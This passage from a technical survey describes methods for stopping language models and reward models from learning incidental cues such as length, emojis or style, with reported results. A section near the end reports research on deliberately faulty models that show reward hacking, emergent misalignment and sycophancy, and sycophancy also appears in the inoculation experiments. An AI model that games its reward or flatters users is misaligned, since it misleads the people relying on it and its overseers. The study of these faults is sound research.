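Here $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, which finds the smallest overall change in weights that should produce the target, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Pairs that push the model towards the target count for more than 1, and pairs that push the other way count for less. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Finally, they trained a new reward model on the weighted data (accuracy in %, averaged over five runs):

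| Questions | Easy: ordinary training | Easy: patterning | Hard: ordinary training | Hard: patterning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 65.5 | 29.9 | 65.9 |
| Maths | 88.7 | 77.3 | 21.4 | 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 | 73.2 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 | 92.8 | 96.9 | 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 | 52.2 | 74.9 | 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 | 73.6 | 42.4 | 56.6 |

Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on easy ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 45.2 points to 17.0. Much of the fall is to be expected when a model stops using a cue that had helped it. On normal comparisons, where the styles match, accuracy went from 70.6% to 69.1%, so the model hadn't become any better at judging content.

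The overall score gives chat, maths, code and safety equal weight, so chat alone contributed 9 of the 14.2 points. The code score hardly changed, although the model's accuracy on easy and hard code comparisons also differed by more than 40 points. The bias in code may have a different source, or the Skywork data may contain few pairs that could correct it.

Length only partly explains which pairs matter. The weights tended to be lower when the chosen response was much longer than the rejected one, but the correlation was only −0.23. Reweighting by length alone overcorrected, so the model did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, and it caused a much larger loss on RewardBench 2.

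The strongest causal evidence comes from a side effect of an intervention against length. On safety questions that a model should answer, accuracy on easy comparisons fell by 44.1 points. Wang and colleagues suspected that the intervention had reduced the weight of training pairs in which a full answer beats a short refusal. They found 2,112 such pairs, about 3% of the data, with an average weight of 0.27. When they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points, while the overall gain on hard comparisons stayed at 14.6. Only these weights had changed, so the experiment links much of the drop to the reduced weight of these pairs.

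Setting the target separately for each kind of question avoided most of this side effect, but the gain on hard comparisons fell to 10.2 points and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 points to 4.3. With this target, the method also gave less weight to a set of pairs whose chosen responses came from an instruction-tuned model and rejected ones from a pretrained model. These pairs look reasonable but helped mostly on easy comparisons. A consistent difference in style between the two models would explain that.

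The same benchmark supplied both the target and the main test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent check. The method also requires a lot of compute, as calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. The weights can be reused within a model family. They raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had a similar bias after ordinary training on the same data, so which pairs sustain the bias seems to depend partly on the model.

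### Changing one feature and keeping the rest

Balancing and reweighting adjust a dataset as a whole, while counterfactual data breaks a correlation within small sets of matched examples. Usually, someone changes only the part of an example that determines the label, for instance by editing a few words of a film review to reverse its verdict.

The second version of VQA, a dataset of questions about images, applies the method on a large scale. It pairs each question with a second image that gives a different answer. For example, "Who is wearing glasses?" appears with two images that have different answers. A model that ignores the images can get at most one of them right.

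Adding ties to preference data is similar, except that quality stays constant and the incidental features change. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) asked which ties are worth adding. They make a tie by copying the chosen response from an ordinary pair and changing only its incidental features, for example deleting its emojis.

A tie can correct a model only if the model prefers one version to the other. Let $m$ be the margin of that preference after ordinary DPO training, and $d$ the difference in incidental features. In the log-linear model used to analyse DPO, the gradient of the tie's loss, averaged over both possible labels, is

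$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

If the model scores both responses equally, the margin $m$ is 0 and the tie produces no update. A large margin produces a large update, but this doesn't always help. Incidental features affect each other's weights, so training on some ties makes the model rely on these features more.

Calculating a tie's exact effect requires gradients and the curvature of the loss. Moya and colleagues show that the margin is a good substitute if the differences $d$ follow a Gaussian distribution with the same shape as the incidental differences in ordinary pairs. The expected reduction in reliance is then proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with a margin of 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. Their selection rule therefore keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction, which requires only running the model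 on the responses.

The rule for selecting ties was also tested with DPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using two tasks. One was a version of the hotel task. The other used pairs of safe and unsafe responses with emojis inserted, usually more of them in the safe response, which was always the better choice. The tests for both tasks reversed the incidental correlation. On the hotel task, the model scored 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties from the same pool. On the emoji task, the scores were 68.4% and 59.3%. For hotels, 300 selected ties also gave a higher score than 750 random ones.

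The selected ties helped more than the other set because they targeted preferences that the model had learned. Extra data or variety can't explain the difference, since both sets were the same size and came from the same source. This result supports the theory behind tie training.

Ties also differ from the flipped pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, in which the rejected response is always the one with the unwanted feature. A tie trains the model to be indifferent to the feature, so it shouldn't turn a preference for lists into a dislike of them. But both methods require changing the feature without changing the response's quality. A program can delete emojis safely, whereas removing flattery may also remove deserved encouragement. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties from natural preference data and how many to use.

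### Training for the worst group

Group-robust training leaves the examples alone and changes what training minimises. Researchers divide the data into groups by label and incidental feature, such as cows on grass and cows elsewhere. Worst-group optimisation then minimises the highest average loss in any group $g$:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in g}\left[\ell(x,y;\theta)\right]$$

If 95% of the cow photographs show grass, a classifier that relies on grass might have a loss of 0.1 on those photographs and 2.5 on the rest, averaging 0.22. A classifier that recognises the animal might have a loss of 0.3 on both. Ordinary training favours the first classifier because its average loss is lower, while worst-group training favours the second because its highest group loss is 0.3 rather than 2.5.

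Researchers can compute these losses only if they know which group each example belongs to. This is sometimes easy for preference data, since a program can sort pairs by whether the chosen response is longer. But free text has no fixed list of features, and labelling even 20 yes-or-no features would define about a million groups, nearly all of them empty or tiny. A high loss can also mean that a group's labels are wrong. If annotators picked short responses mostly by mistake, giving that group priority would train the model to repeat their mistakes.

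Instruction data may lack the group of examples that would be most informative. Tülu 3's invention records include no questions with true premises, so a developer couldn't tell from the loss on those records whether the model corrects people too readily. Reweighting the existing records wouldn't help either, so the developer would have to write new ones with true premises.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as examples of one problem instead of correcting them one at a time. Its method, PRISM, learns a kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs) that is invariant to a group of transformations. A reward built on such a kernel should stay about the same when a transformation changes only the style of a response.

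Ye and colleagues report that their reward models were more accurate on several kinds of data unlike the training set, and that assistants trained with these models relied less on shortcuts. This suggests that changing the objective can weaken a shortcut. However, invariance is always to particular changes, so the developer presumably still has to decide which changes should not affect the reward.

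### Stating the rule in words

Developers can also describe a correlation to a language model during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on restaurant reviews in which they had planted a perfect correlation between ambiance and high ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of each review from 0 to 4. The prompts listed each review's topics, which made the correlation easier to learn. The test reviews reversed the correlation.

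To inoculate the model, the researchers added a sentence to each training prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." They left it out at test time. Over at least ten training runs, the inoculated model was much more accurate on the reversed reviews than a model trained without the sentence, and more accurate than the original Llama. The best of six wordings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Sentences about food or shoe size worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

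Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of why this works. Let $T^*$ be how often the unwanted behaviour appears in the training responses, and $T_s$ how often the untrained model shows it when the prompt contains the sentence. Training then changes the behaviour on ordinary prompts by

$$k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the sentence. Suppose that $T^*$ is 90% and $k$ is 1. If the sentence alone makes the model show the behaviour 80% of the time, training adds only 10 points on ordinary prompts. A model that trains without the sentence, and starts at 5%, gains 85 points.

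If this is right, sentences that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training should protect better against it. The correlation between how strongly a sentence brought out the behaviour and how well it protected was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other experiments. These results suggest that a model learns an incidental correlation to the extent that doing so reduces errors the prompt hasn't already accounted for.

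The method can be sensitive to wording. In one experiment, the training data taught a small model to agree with users about maths. The sentence "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. In another, the training responses were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness in the training prompts also kept the model from learning empathy, probably because playful responses tend to be empathetic. When a test prompt included the claim that ambiance goes with higher ratings, the inoculated restaurant model relied on ambiance more than before.

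Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, put such descriptions into the loss. They write one statement of the intended rule and one of a misleading rule. Let $\mathcal{L}_0$ be the ordinary loss, $\mathcal{L}_+$ the loss when the prompt begins with the intended rule and $\mathcal{L}_-$ the loss when it begins with the misleading one. Training minimises

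$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda\left(\mathcal{L}_+ - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_-\right)$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the added terms. Because of the minus sign, training makes the answer in the data less likely when the prompt states the misleading rule.

In the simplest test, each of 200 examples gives two numbers and an answer halfway between them, such as 8 and 12 with the answer 10. The model could add 2 to the first number or subtract 2 from the second, and both rules fit every example. Given 17 and 5, the first rule produces 19 and the second produces 3. After ordinary training, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. With the new loss, 96.3% to 100% of its answers followed whichever rule the researchers had stated, even though the test prompts didn't mention a rule. When the researchers kept the ordinary loss and added the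 intended rule to the training prompts, only 36.8% to 56.3% of answers followed it.

Filtering or reweighting the data could not have solved this problem, because no example distinguishes between the two rules. The statement provided information that was missing from the data.

The new loss had less of an advantage on synthetic medical cases that included an early suggestion about the diagnosis. The suggestion was right in 70% of the training cases that had one, and always misleading in the test cases. Accuracy was 37.0% after ordinary training, 43.7% with the intended rule added to the training prompts and 45.2% with the new loss, so stating the rule was enough to get most of the gain. On gender-related comments from Jigsaw, a dataset of toxic comments, adding the rule to the prompts didn't help, but the new loss raised Llama's average F1 score from 0.76 to 0.86.

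Wichers and colleagues train the model to give the data's responses when the prompt states the misleading rule, while Gao and colleagues train it not to give them. Both methods may work because only Gao and colleagues also train on the plain prompts, where the correlation still affects the model and the added terms have to counteract it. Testing both on the same data would help settle which is better.

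### Whether supervised learning had a precedent

Older classifiers couldn't follow instructions, so neither method has an exact precedent in supervised learning. The closest relative of inoculation is probably ensemble debiasing. Researchers first train a weak classifier on incidental features alone, such as NLI hypotheses without their premises. While they train the main classifier, they add the weak one's margin to its own:

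$$m = m_{\text{weak}} + m_{\text{main}}$$

Suppose the main classifier still gives both answers equal probability. The example changes its weights in proportion to 0.05 if the weak classifier favours the right answer by 3 in log-odds, and 0.95 if it favours the wrong answer by the same amount. The main classifier therefore learns mostly from examples on which the cue fails, and the researchers drop the weak classifier at test time. An inoculation sentence similarly accounts for the correlation during training and is absent afterwards. Wang and colleagues mention a version for reward models in which a separate component captures the effect of length.

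Ensemble debiasing depends on examples that break the pattern. Inoculation helped with the restaurant reviews even though none of them broke the pattern, presumably because Llama could already recognise a favourable review.

### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

Incidental features are correlated with each other, so removing one from a reward can change how an assistant learns the rest. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response:

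| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its score on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, which rules out reinforcement learning by itself as the cause.

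The formula for the best trade-off between reward and drift shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose that length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution in the original model's responses, each with a variance of 1, and that their covariance is −0.6 because hedging takes extra words. The reward gives both a weight of 0.5, and the drift penalty $\beta$ is 1. Training then raises average confidence by $0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. If the developer removes length from the reward, the increase becomes 0.5, even though the weight on confidence is unchanged, because the preference for long responses no longer holds confidence down.

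If length and confidence were unrelated in the original model's responses, confidence would rise by 0.5 with or without the change. The same correction to a reward model can therefore be harmless for one assistant and harmful for another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish these cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. They recommend training an assistant with the corrected reward, or using it to select among an assistant's responses, and then measuring several features of the results.

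The experiment doesn't establish that confidence caused the fall in accuracy, because the responses also became shorter, which left less room to recall or work out a fact. The 15-point drop is also large compared with the small rise in confidence. Shortening the responses by the same amount in another way would help separate the two explanations.

Published remedies can have similar problems. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method that adjusts rewards for length on five reward models. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones. When they used the adjusted rewards to choose the best of several maths answers, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed had enough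 evidence to rule out substitution. The main results for patterning don't rule it out either, because they come from fixed benchmarks. Lamparth and colleagues note that supervised classifiers have also switched to a second cue after researchers suppressed the first.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training is meant to improve a model without new labels by training it to give similar answers across samples or versions of a prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested seven such methods on 108 models deliberately trained to have a fault. One method samples three answers and trains the model on the one the model is most confident in. Another trains the model to answer a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue.

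The most effective methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in about 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75%, but every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. The overall effect was close to neutral for models trained on the link between ambiance and high ratings.

The neutral result makes sense for methods that select among the model's own answers. A model that has learned to rate ambiance reviews highly will usually do so in all three samples, so choosing the most confident one changes nothing. The paper proves that selection increases a fault if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and reduces it if they are less likely to. If scores are unrelated to the fault, selection should have little effect.

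Further tests suggest that much of the improvement in reward hacking and emergent misalignment came from training on the model's own outputs, even without selection. Those faults may be unstable enough that further such training weakens them. A planted correlation can survive this training because the model's outputs still contain it.

### What developers need to know in advance

Most of these remedies require someone to identify the incidental feature before training:

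| Remedy | What the developer has to supply | Feature named in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing by phrase or length | A way to detect the feature | Yes |
| Adversarial filtering | Labels and a classifier that finds the cue easy | No |
| Patterning | A benchmark on which the cue is sometimes misleading | Indirectly |
| Counterfactual pairs and ties | A way to change one feature without changing others | Yes |
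| Worst-group training | The feature's value for every example | Yes |
| Inoculation and task-level priors | A description of the unwanted rule | Yes |
| GRASP | A decision about whether to block the direction it finds | No |
| Consistency training by selection | Nothing about the feature | No |

Methods that don't require naming the suspect features have other drawbacks. Adversarial filtering discards easy examples, whether they are easy because of a cue or because of real knowledge. Patterning can work without a list of suspect features in the training data, but the features that RM-Bench varies, length and formatting, were chosen in advance.

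A developer who knew about the link between "elucidate" and code in Tülu 3 could reword some of the coding prompts or add other requests that use the word. The link would be much harder to correct if it were unknown. Adversarial filtering needs a label to predict, and ordinary instruction data has none. GRASP blocks only the strongest direction, and one word in such a large mixture is unlikely to produce it.
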